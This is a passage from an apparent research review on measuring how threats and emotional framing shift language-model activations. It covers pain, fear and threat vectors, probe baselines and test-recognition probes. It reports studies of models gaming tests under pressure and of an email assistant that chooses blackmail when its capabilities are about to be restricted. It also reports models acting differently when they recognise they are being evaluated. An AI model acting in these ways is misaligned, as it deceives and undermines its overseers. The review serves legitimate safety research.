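Emotional versions moved the activations 0.22 on average, about three times as far as neutralised versions and six times as far as paraphrases, though the paper summarises both ratios as three to four times. Disgust and fear moved the activations furthest and reduced accuracy most. Among the other emotions, a larger shift in activations did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Joy, for example, moved the activations further than sadness did but reduced accuracy less than half as much.

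A linear probe classified activations by whether the text was original, emotional, neutralised or paraphrased. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.998 for emotional text. Its score for paraphrased text was 0.888, even though paraphrasing had no consistent effect on the model's accuracy. A classifier can therefore detect a change in wording almost as well when the change doesn't consistently affect the answers.

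The distances are also flawed because they are computed from an average over all tokens, including the emotional words themselves. If 10 of a problem's 50 tokens are emotional, they make up 20% of the average, which shifts even if they have no influence on how the model processes the rest. Barenholtz's fixed word vectors separated emotions without any model running, which shows how much such an average can pick up from the words alone.

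The selection of texts also increased the gap, because the researchers kept the rewrite least similar to the original among those that preserved the mathematics. The paraphrases, by contrast, mostly kept the original sentences and added filler such as "initially" and "exactly". The neutralised versions are the fairer comparison because they also rebuild the sentences. Dokme and colleagues did not report distances for the archaic and bureaucratic rewrites, which would help most because they could show how far a harmless but drastic change of style moves the activations.

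TEMPER also did not test threats to the model. Its fear versions describe frightened people in the problem, such as employees "trapped on this tour". The study supports the claim that emotional wording can lower accuracy and changes activations more than mild rewording does, but it cannot show whether a model processes a threat against itself differently.

### Eight follow-up messages to a coding model

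*Under Pressure*, Usman's study of small models given impossible coding tasks, included a message labelled as a threat. Each conversation had three user messages. The first set a task, such as summing any list in constant time without loops. The second reported test results in one of eight tones, and the third asked for a final answer. Four tasks, eight tones and five random seeds made 160 conversations with Qwen 3.5 0.8B.

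The table shows how many of the 20 final answers in each condition met each criterion. The conversation included the visible tests but not the hidden ones. The last column is the length of the difference between each condition's average activation and the calm condition's average at layer 23, the final layer.

| Message | Honesty wording | Shortcut wording | Passed all visible tests | Passed all hidden tests | Passed all visible, not all hidden | Distance from calm |
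|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.84 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 24.64 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 24.27 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 39.24 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 27.77 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 41.01 |
| Pressure | 0 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 24.13 |

Usman reported no significance tests. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives *p* = 0.49 for the difference in shortcut wording between threat and calm, and *p* = 0.13 for honesty wording. After the threat, 9 answers passed all visible tests, compared with 1 after the calm message. The counts for hidden tests were also 9 and 1. Each difference gives *p* = 0.008 if we treat the runs as independent, though they cover only four tasks. These are the clear behavioural differences between the two messages, but the threat may not have caused them.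 The calm message asked for a truthful answer and also stated that no honest general solution existed, which discouraged the model from writing code that tried to pass. The threat message also hinted that nobody was checking the hidden tests.

The scoring also made the result more likely. Usman counted an answer as a shortcut if it contained phrases such as "visible tests" or "narrow shortcut", and the pressure message contained both. The calm message contained "cannot" and "general case", which counted as honesty. A model that only repeated the user's words would have produced much of the contrast between calm and pressure.

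A second problem is that Usman read the activations at the last token of each answer. Activations there would differ between an answer that explains why a task is impossible and one that supplies code, even if the user's tone had no lasting effect. The 220-token limit may also have cut some answers off mid-sentence. Usman describes extracting activations for "each response text". If the model read that text without the preceding conversation, the threat could have affected the activations only through the wording of the answer. The third message also differed between conditions.

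The distances lack a noise floor. The calm row is zero by definition, because it compares the calm average with itself. Two separate batches of calm answers would not have matched exactly. If *S* is the variance of the activations between runs, summed over all their entries, and each average covers *n* runs, then:

expected squared distance = true squared distance + 2*S*/*n*

Suppose individual answers typically lie 60 units from their condition's average. With 20 runs per condition, noise alone would put two conditions' averages about 19 units apart. Usman did not report this spread, but two pressure–calm distances for the same model hint at its size. The table gives 24.13, and the paper also gives 34.24, apparently from a separate rerun. The 10-unit gap is more than half the range between the seven conditions.

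Usman also compared the directions of the shifts. The cosine similarity was 0.957 between approval, in which senior leaders were watching a demo, and urgency, in which a system was down. Between curiosity and urgency it was −0.252. Usman computed every direction by subtracting the same calm average, so unrelated conditions would not score zero. For three unrelated vectors *a*, *b* and *c* of equal length, the cosine between *a* − *c* and *b* − *c* is 0.5. The approval and urgency score is well above that, but both messages urged the model to ship something, and the answers that followed passed the tests at similar rates.

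In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, one axis accounted for 59.5% of the variation between the seven conditions. That axis closely matched a division into positive and negative messages (cosine 0.951). Usman made this division by hand after the fact and left out approval and urgency.

The study ended with a steering pilot on four prompts, each offering an honest option and a shortcut. The pilot added a pressure or calm vector, scaled to length 4, at layer 23.

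| Model | Shortcut probability, no steering | With pressure vector | With calm vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

The larger model moved in the expected direction and the smaller one in the opposite direction. Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent circuits for honesty, or that four prompts are too few to tell. Steering at layer 23 may also explain the difference, because no layers remain after it to process the change, so the vector acts almost directly on the next-token scores, including those for "A" and "B". The pilot also had no random vector of the same length for comparison.

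### Choosing the token, layer and scale

Reading activations before the model replies avoids the largest problem in *Under Pressure*. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used the final prompt token because it follows the whole context and precedes the response. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same marker, so this token is also identical across framings. Its activations can still carry information about a planned reply, so it helps to take a second reading at an earlier shared token, such as the full stop of a closing instruction.

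Averaging over a fixed set of shared tokens after the threat is also reasonable, but averaging over the whole prompt is not, because it includes the threat itself. Max pooling, which takes the highest value of each signal across all tokens, is even riskier because that value will often come from the threatening words.

In ordinary text classification, the choice between reading the last token and pooling across tokens matters less consistently. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging over a whole review raised the AUROC of sentiment probes by only 0.006 to 0.015 over the last token, and none of the differences was significant. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that last-token readings worked best for detecting environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content. Researchers should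 fix the method beforehand or choose it on prompts they do not use for the final test.

Comparing activations across layers requires a common scale, because the residual stream gets longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes this growth to each layer adding to the stream. An early report, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. Distances between prompts also grow. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, the smallest distance between any two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last.

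Software can cause a jump in distance at the last layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that the standard Hugging Face code for Qwen2 and Llama applies a final normalisation step, which rescales activations, to the last layer's activations but not to those it returns from earlier layers. Usman used Hugging Face code for Qwen 3.5. If that code does the same, the rescaling may explain why distances stayed below 2.5 through layer 22 and then jumped at layer 23 for all seven messages.

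Raw distances also differ between models. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) measured final-layer activations about 140 units long in Llama 3.1 8B and 300 to 330 units long in Qwen 2.5 7B. A shift of 30 units would be about a fifth of the vector's length in Llama and about a tenth in Qwen. Dividing the distance a threat produces by the distance a paraphrase produces, at the same layer of the same model, removes most of this problem.

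If a threat probe already succeeds in the first layers, differences in vocabulary are the most likely explanation. *StateSwap* (2026) first compared Chinese and English instructions, and a classifier could separate the two from the shallow layers to the deep ones, plausibly because so many words differed. The paper then settled on prompts with the same question and options that asked the model either to pick the right option or to eliminate the wrong ones.

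### Baselines for a framing classifier

A random-label baseline checks whether the probe is fitting noise. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the framing labels, retrains the probe and tests it on new prompts. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. That study used 653 scenarios in six framings each. It kept all versions of a scenario together in either the training or the test data, because a probe can otherwise score better on a scenario just from having been trained on other versions of it.

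Shuffled labels do not control for wording, because wording correlates with the real labels but not the shuffled ones. A second baseline therefore predicts the label from the text alone. In the mental health study, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.89 to 0.94, while probes tested on a framing absent from their training data scored 0.73 to 0.83. The probe scores suggest that some of the signal carries over to new wordings, but a fair comparison would test the word-frequency classifier on the same unseen framing. The probes also predicted the type of response rather than the framing, using activations from the end of that response, so they had the same problem as Usman's measurements.

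*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows both possible outcomes of such a comparison. One probe detected whether a question concerned events after the model's training data with 98.2% accuracy, but text features such as the year reached 94.0% to 95.2%. The paper calls that result a manipulation check and "not evidence of internals". Another probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, beat the text baseline by 7.4 points. By the same standard, a probe that detects the word "erased" in a threat confirms only that the prompt contained that word.

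Misleading wording makes the test harder. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a request called for. The probes got every part of the label right on 94% of ordinary requests, compared with 83% to 86% for text baselines. On 220 requests with deceptive surface cues, the probes scored 60% and the text baselines scored 36% to 39%. A similar test for threats would include mildly worded threats and friendly messages about erasing old files.

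If the framing always appears with some other difference, no baseline can separate their effects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and it reached 100% accuracy. But each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, and a probe for the dataset also reached 100%. After the researchers removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

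Sahoo and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a reasoning signal even if there was one. Each reasoning type corresponded to one dataset, so removing the dataset signal also removed any reasoning signal. Their conclusion that the probe had detected only format is therefore too strong. A threat study runs the same risk if every threatening prompt comes from one source and every neutral prompt from another. To avoid this, each task needs to appear in every framing, and each framing needs to be written in several styles.

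Two more checks test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model itself. The first runs the probe on an untrained copy of the network. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes on networks with re-initialised parameters beat chance but did far worse than probes on the trained model. The second subtracts the probe's accuracy on a control task from its accuracy on the real one, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) did for grammatical properties. A probe flexible enough to learn almost anything will score well on both tasks, so the difference will be small.

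## Measuring fear, threat and pain concepts with activation vectors

Activation distances and framing classifiers can show that a threat changes a model's internals, but not which concepts it makes more active. To find out which, researchers score the prompt on a concept vector for fear, threat or pain. The meaning of the score depends on how they built the vector and where in the conversation they take the score.

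### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "desperate" and "calm", inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote the source text itself: short stories in which a character experiences one of the emotions. Each emotion had 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories in all. The researchers then took four steps:

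1. They averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting from the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half of the variance in its activations, and deleted those components from each emotion vector.

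Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token, and their averages are (5, 6) for afraid, (5, 2) for angry and (2, 1) for calm. The mean of the three is (4, 3), so the afraid vector is (5, 6) − (4, 3) = (1, 3). If neutral text varies mostly in the first number, deleting that component leaves (0, 3).

The stories for each emotion covered the same topics, so the subtraction largely cancels out subject matter. Deleting the neutral components reduced token-to-token noise, but Sofroniew and colleagues reached the same qualitative findings without that step. They took most readings at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

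The vector for "afraid" therefore points from the average emotional story towards fearful ones, not from neutral text towards fearful text. A raw score of zero has no special meaning, so a fear score on a threatening prompt is informative only when compared with the score on a control prompt.

The baseline also affects how similar two emotions appear. In the toy model, before the deletion, subtracting the average of all emotions gives an afraid vector of (1, 3) and an angry vector of (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −0.45. If we subtract a neutral average of (1, 1) instead, the vectors become (4, 5) and (4, 1), and their similarity is +0.80. Subtracting the average of all emotions makes the vectors add up to zero, which forces the average dot product between different emotions below zero.

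### Four read-out tests

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked the vectors on text they had not used to build them. The "afraid" vector promoted output tokens such as "panic" and "terror", and user messages that described danger or loss without naming fear or sadness raised the "afraid" and "sad" scores. Four further tests are more useful for interpreting a threat experiment.

In one template, a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg (safe) to 8,000 mg (life-threatening). At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear systematic difference. In late layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the dangerous dose, including on the user's own words. The user expressed no fear, so the score must have reflected the danger of the situation.

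A high fear score on a threatening prompt can also mean that the model represents a danger to somebody in the prompt, which is another reason to include a calm warning as a control.

Another prompt described a couple's ten-year marriage as "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described their anniversary party in words identical across both versions. On the shared words, the "happy" score barely differed between versions in early layers. In late layers, the difference was largest at the word "throwing", remained small through the rest of the description, and was pronounced again just before the reply.

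This supports measuring a threat's effect at shared tokens that come after it, such as the closing full stop in the pump prompts. But any emotional opening may raise the score at those tokens, so a raised score doesn't show that the threat changed how the model handled the task. The lack of a raised score in an early layer is also weak evidence that the threat had no effect.

**Negation.** Early layers gave similar positive scores at the emotion word whether users said they were feeling the emotion or said they were not. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped almost to zero. A threat experiment can use the same check with a sentence like "You will not be shut down, whatever you answer", which contains most of a threat's vocabulary. If it scores as high as the real threat, the vector is probably detecting the words rather than the threat.

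Sofroniew and colleagues used eight user messages for which a suitable reply would express a different emotion from the user's, so that they could separate the user's emotion from that of the planned reply. In one, a user said that AI made them nervous. In another, a user complained that the last answer was a waste of time.

They compared scores at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after the label "Assistant", and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. Scores at the colon correlated with scores in the reply at *r* = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. Scores at the two positions before the reply correlated with each other at only 0.11.

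The test used only eight prompts, and the "loving" score rose at the colon in all of them. If the correlations pool many emotions, this general shift towards a caring tone would account for part of the 0.87 correlation. The result still suggests that a fear score at the colon, the last token before the reply, largely reflects the coming reply. A model preparing a calm answer to a threat could score high on fear at the user's full stop and low at the colon.

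### Whose emotion a vector represents

To test whether the model represents the user's emotions separately from those of the Assistant, the character the model plays, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each character had a randomly chosen emotion. They built vectors for each character's emotion from the tokens of each character's turns.

The vector for the user's fear on the user's turns closely resembled the vector for the Assistant's fear on the Assistant's turns, and both represent the present speaker's fear. The vector for the Assistant's fear on the user's turns likewise resembled the vector for the user's fear on the Assistant's turns, and both represent the other speaker's fear. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles, so a score on one gives little information about the score on the other.

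| Vector | Read on the user's message | Read on the Assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Present speaker | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
| Other speaker | Assistant's emotion | User's emotion |

The vectors built from stories are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors. On the words of a threat, the usual "afraid" score should therefore mostly reflect the user's fear or, as in the Tylenol test, a danger in the situation. Testing whether the model represents the Assistant as afraid while it reads the threat requires an other-speaker vector. Even that score would be ambiguous, because other-speaker vectors also seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion.

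Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant representations specific to the Assistant. They obtained very similar vectors when they replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". A high present-speaker fear score during a reply therefore means roughly that whoever is speaking is afraid. The same vector would apply to a frightened character in a novel, so the score can't show that the model treats a threat to itself differently from a threat to a character.

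They also looked for a signal that stays active for as long as a character has an emotion, even when the current words are unrelated to it. They generated dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or discussed something unrelated, and trained a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions the character had. The classifier was right on 39% to 83% of held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance.

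But on ordinary documents, the classifier's scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. If a lasting state exists, the model may represent it nonlinearly or retrieve it when needed by attending to earlier tokens.

In a threat experiment, a fear score can return to normal while the threat still affects behaviour. An agent that reads a threat early in a long task can attend to those words again later, when it chooses an action. Researchers should therefore measure the score at several points, including when the agent chooses its action.

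One of the paper's case studies shows how easily a score can mix several characters' emotions. An AI email assistant learns that an executive named Kyle is about to restrict its capabilities and is having an affair. The "desperate" score first rose sharply on Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the secret. It rose further when the model read about the restrictions, and it stayed high while the model reasoned and decided on blackmail. An average over the whole prompt would combine Kyle's desperation with the Assistant's.

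Across six versions of this prompt, with 50 runs each, "desperate" scores tended to be higher on the versions that led to more blackmail. Six prompts are too few to establish a precise relationship, and differences in their content could have changed both the score and the behaviour. The vector's activation can also rise without any threat, as it did in a coding session when the model wrote that it had already used 501,000 tokens.

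### How precise a fear score is

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the construction on a version of Gemma 2 27B without chat training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each vector scored higher on its own stories than on ordinary text, by a median of 2.1 standard deviations. The highest-scoring passages were usually emotional as a whole.

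The highest-scoring individual tokens were much less informative. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the top token in a collection of 47,274 documents was a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word. Random directions scored highest on such tokens even more often, so this is partly a general property of extreme scores. In 148 cases a top document contained the emotion's name, but that word was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them.

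A researcher who looks for the token with the highest fear score in a threatening prompt may pick a comma that tends to score high regardless of the threat. Subtracting scores for the same token in matched prompts with and without the threat cancels that tendency.

Hollowell also found that related fear vectors were hard to tell apart at high scores. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear words supplied only 72 different peaks out of a possible 320. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages. Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" on this text.

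If a threat raises the scores for "afraid", "scared" and "frightened", the result is closer to one finding than to three. A fear vector that responds most strongly to bodily fear may miss threats to software, which has no body. Researchers should check that the vector detects shutdown threats before they interpret a low score as the absence of fear.

### Separating pain from fear

*The Pain Axis* by Tagliabue and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether models represent threats of future harm differently from insults, which may already count as harm. It built pain vectors for 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including 11 base models and 14 trained to follow instructions.

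The main dataset had 200 sentences. Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, with 20 sentences for each type. The other half were controls that shared one property with pain: fear without harm, anger or disgust, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. One version of the dataset used natural language, and another used rigid templates in which only one or two words changed between categories.

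Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers read the activations at the colon. To get the pain vectors, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the principal components that explained half of the variance among the controls. On held-out sentences, the pain vectors had an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 for natural sentences and 0.85 to 0.94 for templates.

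Further controls tested whether the vectors detected injury rather than pain. Sentences describing a painless injury scored between −0.4 and +0.3 on the natural-language vector, depending on the model, while pain sentences scored about +0.7 to +0.9. But the painless injuries scored higher than the other controls in every model, so the vector detects injury to some extent. A threat such as "I will punch you" may therefore score higher partly because it implies injury.

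Tagliabue and colleagues then scored 420 short conversations in 21 categories, taking each score at the point where the model was about to reply. The table shows averages across the models on the standardised scale described earlier. The kind messages come from a separate set of 60.

| Conversation | Pain score | Fear score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model, all 11 categories | +0.43 | +0.16 |
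| Shutdown threats only | +0.23 | +0.70 |
| User's own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |
| Kind messages to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 |
| Neutral conversations | −0.35 | −0.74 |

In all 25 models, harm aimed at the model had a higher average pain score than the user's suffering. Word associations alone did not explain this gap. The researchers built the same vector from four sets of fixed word vectors, and the resulting vectors separated pain sentences from controls fairly well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.88). But the gap ranged from −0.44 to +0.30 with these vectors, compared with 1.03 in the language models.

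Some of the gap may still come from differences in content. The harm category consisted mainly of hostility and pressure, while the suffering category covered grief, abuse and illness. Users who described physical pain scored −1.43, lower than users who asked factual questions, which would be strange if the vector detected pain in general. The earlier self-insult test is better evidence that the target matters, because it changed the target and kept nearly all the words the same.

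Shutdown threats raised the fear score by 1.44 and the pain score by 0.58 relative to neutral conversations. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this difference to mean that the models treat shutdown as a threat rather than as present harm.

The fear and pain vectors had different baselines. The researchers built the fear vector by subtracting neutral sentences, but built the pain vector by subtracting controls that included fear sentences. Subtracting fear sentences lowers the pain score of anything that resembles fear. With these baselines, the natural-language pain vector and the fear vector had a cosine similarity of only +0.12. When the researchers built both against the same neutral baseline in 23 of the models, the similarity rose to +0.58.

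The low pain score for shutdown threats is therefore partly a result of the method. Scoring the threats on pain and fear vectors that share a neutral baseline would be a fairer test. The high fear score is more reliable, but information about the stakes could explain it, because none of the neutral conversations included a calm warning of an equally serious loss.

Tagliabue and colleagues could not separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's, and swapping the roles hardly changed the score. When the model is about to reply, the network, the Assistant character and the next speaker all coincide.

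Giving the model another identity made little difference either. In a version with neutral speaker labels, harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 whether the next speaker was Claude, Marie Curie or a talking teapot, compared with +0.55 with no identity. Harms that apply only to an AI, such as shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the character was not an AI, and the score dropped in 16 of the 25 models. That drop might reflect something specific to AI, but the researchers couldn't tell how fully the models had adopted the characters.

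These results are consistent with the present-speaker vectors in Claude, though neither study proves that the two kinds of vector represent the same thing. A higher pain score after an insult is evidence that the model represents harm to whoever speaks next. Steering with emotion or pain vectors changed behaviour in both studies, but that doesn't show whose emotion or pain the vectors represent.

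### Threat vectors from matched vignettes

Researchers can also build a vector for threat itself. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did so for a simulated town of 25 characters, all played by Mistral Small 24B and divided into two groups. They distinguished realistic threats to safety and resources from symbolic threats to values and traditions.

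For each type, the researchers wrote vignettes of one to three sentences in which the other group posed a threat, and matched controls in which it did not. For example, the other group might attack the characters' values in a threat vignette and respect those values in the control. They built each vector from the last-token activations of 120 vignettes per condition and tested it on 300 others per condition.

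The separation, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group), was 2.90 for realistic threats and 1.25 for symbolic ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.81. Controls on the same topics scored near or below zero, so the topic alone did not produce high scores.

The test vignettes were similar to those used to build the vectors. The researchers used GPT to paraphrase hand-written examples while keeping the same structure. The vectors could also be separating threats from controls by individual words, such as "attack" in a threat and "respect" in its control. Abdurahman and colleagues argue that the vectors capture more than surface form because separation increased in later layers, but those layers can also carry information about individual words.

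The statements that assigned feelings to each character control for vocabulary more tightly. Every statement had two clauses about realistic threats and two about symbolic ones, each beginning with either "You strongly feel that" or "You do not feel that", so even the no-threat statements mentioned threats. The realistic-threat statements still scored far above the no-threat statements on the realistic-threat vector (*d* = 3.45).

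That difference could reflect a response to the phrases "strongly feel" and "do not feel". Comparing realistic-only with symbolic-only statements avoids this problem, because both contain each phrase twice. On a vector built to distinguish the two types of threat, these statements differed by a reported *d* of 0.96, though the accompanying *t*-value suggests a figure nearer 1.6. Both figures are well below the 3.95 measured on vignettes with the same vector. The model's activations still differed between the two types of threat, but differences in vocabulary and setting may explain much of the separation between vignettes.

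A high threat score may also not be specific to threat. Symbolic-threat statements differed from no-threat statements by 2.91 on the symbolic-threat vector, but by 6.38 on a hostility vector. A threat experiment should therefore include vectors for fear and for related concepts such as anger and hostility.

All these threats were between groups of simulated people. Before using the realistic-threat vector to study a threat against a model, a researcher would need to show that "you will be shut down and erased" scores higher on the vector than a sentence such as "you will be asked to try again".

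### Comparing scores across models

Fear scores are not directly comparable across models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) added a "desperate" vector to several models, scaling it to a similar fraction of each model's residual stream. The projection onto that vector rose by 49 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B and by 4,932 in that of Gemma 3 1B.

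Jeong attributes much of this gap to how tightly activations cluster around one direction. The average cosine similarity between unrelated neutral sentences was 0.686 in the Llama model and 0.988 in the Gemma model. Differences in the length of the residual stream vectors may also matter, because the size of the added vector depended on that length. Jeong tried dividing the increases by one minus the neutral similarity, but this widened the gap. The Gemma increase went from about 100 times the Llama increase to more than 2,000 times.

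The extraction method also affects the results. In all seven comparisons in the same study, vectors built while models wrote stories separated the emotions better than vectors built while they read passages. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the average cosine similarity between emotions was 0.441 with writing and 0.596 with reading. A comparison that used writing for one model and reading for another would partly measure this difference in method.

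The vectors for opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, did not have a negative cosine similarity in any of Jeong's models. Jeong suggests that small models may have less capacity to organise emotions by pleasantness. The choice of baseline may also explain this. Jeong subtracted a neutral average, so each vector still contains whatever all the emotions share. Anthropic instead subtracted the average of all emotions.

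The best layer also varies between models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) compared Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At each layer, they found the main axis along which the emotion vectors varied and correlated it with human ratings of pleasantness. The highest correlations were similar, at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, but occurred at very different depths.

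In Apertus, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked in the first 40% of the layers. With stories written by Apertus, it then fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2. Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the network could therefore work well for one model and poorly for another. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed similar across layers, so the information about pleasantness may have moved to another axis rather than disappeared.

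The choice of source stories mattered most for measuring emotional intensity. With stories written by Gemma, the correlation between the second axis and human ratings of intensity reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With stories written by Apertus, it reached only 0.17 and 0.21. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant but differ in intensity, so a weak set of stories could make them harder to tell apart.

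Some models also separate emotions more clearly than others. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of emotions in Reddit comments. The classifiers' average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer of Gemma-2-9B, but ranged from about 0.55 to 0.89 across the layers of Mistral-7B. A larger rise in fear in one model may therefore reflect a more accurate measurement rather than a stronger response to the threat.

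Tagliabue and colleagues standardised scores within each model, which removes differences in scale between models. But a text's standardised score also depends on the other texts in the pool. More than half of their 420 conversations contained harm aimed at the model, so a threat would stand out less there than among ordinary requests. Comparing models therefore requires that they all read the same pool.

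Researchers can also compare relationships between emotions instead of scores. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong had twelve models read passages from the same 21 categories and compared each model's pattern of differences between categories. This can show that two models organise emotions similarly, but not that a threat activates fear more in one of them.

The simplest approach for threat experiments is to compare each model only with itself. A researcher can count how many models score a threat above its matched control, just as Tagliabue and colleagues counted the models in which harm scored above the user's suffering. This works even if the models' scores are on different scales, but it doesn't show which model reacts most.

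## Checking whether the model has recognised a test

A model that scores high on fear after a threat may also have recognised the prompt as a safety test, and that recognition, rather than fear, may change its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues studied blackmail in an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to blackmail anyone in their scenario. Anthropic held back full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. It explained in Haiku's system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, that Haiku often wrote that it was being tested, and that it expected Haiku had recognised the tests in other runs too (quoted in Willison, 2025).

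Threats of shutdown seem especially likely to cause this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports particularly high rates of unstated test recognition in scenarios that tested self-preservation when the model faced shutdown. The researchers saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and others, so recognising a test does not always change what a model does.

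Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour, even without a threat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment with tentative results. The experiment used a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If a threat also suggests to the model that it is being tested, it could sharply reduce cheating in one model and barely affect its predecessor.

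### How researchers build a test-recognition probe

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama 3.3-70B from pairs of short dialogues. In one pair, a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the answer is "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. The researchers averaged the activations at the answer separately for each version and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored new prompts by projecting each token's activation onto this difference and averaging the results.

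They repeated this with six sets of training examples at all 80 layers, which gave 480 probes, and kept the best layer for each set. The probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.816 on a collection of test and real-use prompts, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They used the same collection to choose the layer, so 0.816 is probably a little too high, but the gap from the baselines is large.

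Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts from deception evaluations. It classified 37% of one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the other three. Conversations that already contained a deceptive action tended to look more test-like than honest ones, which is another reason for a threat study to take the score before the model replies.

Hua and colleagues (2025) used a smaller set of 16 prompt pairs, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) later reused. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one is framed as deployment, such as "You are talking to a real user:", and the other as evaluation, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe is the average difference between their activations at the last token. These framings are explicit, whereas a threat is only a hint that the model is being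 tested, so researchers also need to check the probe on prompts with indirect cues.

### Separating the format of a test from its context

Many test-recognition probes are trained to distinguish exam questions from chat messages, so they can succeed by detecting the layout of an exam. Devbunova examined this in Llama 3.1 8B by varying a prompt's format separately from whether it was for evaluation or real use.

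| Format | Evaluation context | Real-use context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Original user messages from ShareGPT |

ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote compatible messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, with instructions not to mention an evaluation.

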